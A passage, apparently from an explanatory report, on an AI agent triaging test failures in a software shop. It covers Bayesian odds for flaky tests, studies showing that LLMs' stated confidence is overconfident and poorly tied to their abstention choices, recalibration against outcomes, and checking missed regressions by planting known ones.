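The odds for the second failure therefore fall from 9 to about 0.86, a probability of 46%. If the agent had answered "diagnose" both times, the shop would have had no way to tell the two failures apart. The adjustment is valid only if real regressions and noise still look the way they did before. If the shop moves its tests to slower machines, a timeout is no longer the same evidence of a regression, and the agent has to learn the new flake rates.

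It is also safer to apply the threshold outside the model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models, mostly from 2025, a very difficult exam with one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if at least 99% sure. The models answered almost everything at every penalty from 0.1 to 100, even when told to base the decision on their own confidence.

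The researchers then applied the correct threshold themselves to the confidence each model had stated. For penalties of 10 or more, this improved the results of all ten models, so the stated probabilities were useful. GPT-5-mini's average, scaled by the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But the probabilities were much too high, since all ten averages were still negative and a model that never answered would have scored zero.

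A model's reported confidence may also partly reflect its willingness to commit to an answer, rather than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to submit the answer or abstain. The ratings were more closely related to that choice than to whether the answer was correct.

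A company can correct such errors by comparing the agent's past estimates with outcomes. If only 10% of the failures that an agent rated 40% likely to be real were real, the company reads the next "40%" as 10%. Ding and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B on quiz questions and cut its calibration error from 0.62 to 0.03. Damani and colleagues measured an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, which shows that the correction needs fresh labels whenever the setting changes.

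In daily use those labels are hard to get, because the shop learns the truth mainly about the failures it diagnoses. It could diagnose a random 5% of the failures its agent dismisses, but with the $1 check from before, that would cost about $900 per 1,000 signals and find only one missed regression per 8,000 signals. Occasionally planting a known regression in a copy of the shop that no customer uses would reveal a rising miss rate much sooner.
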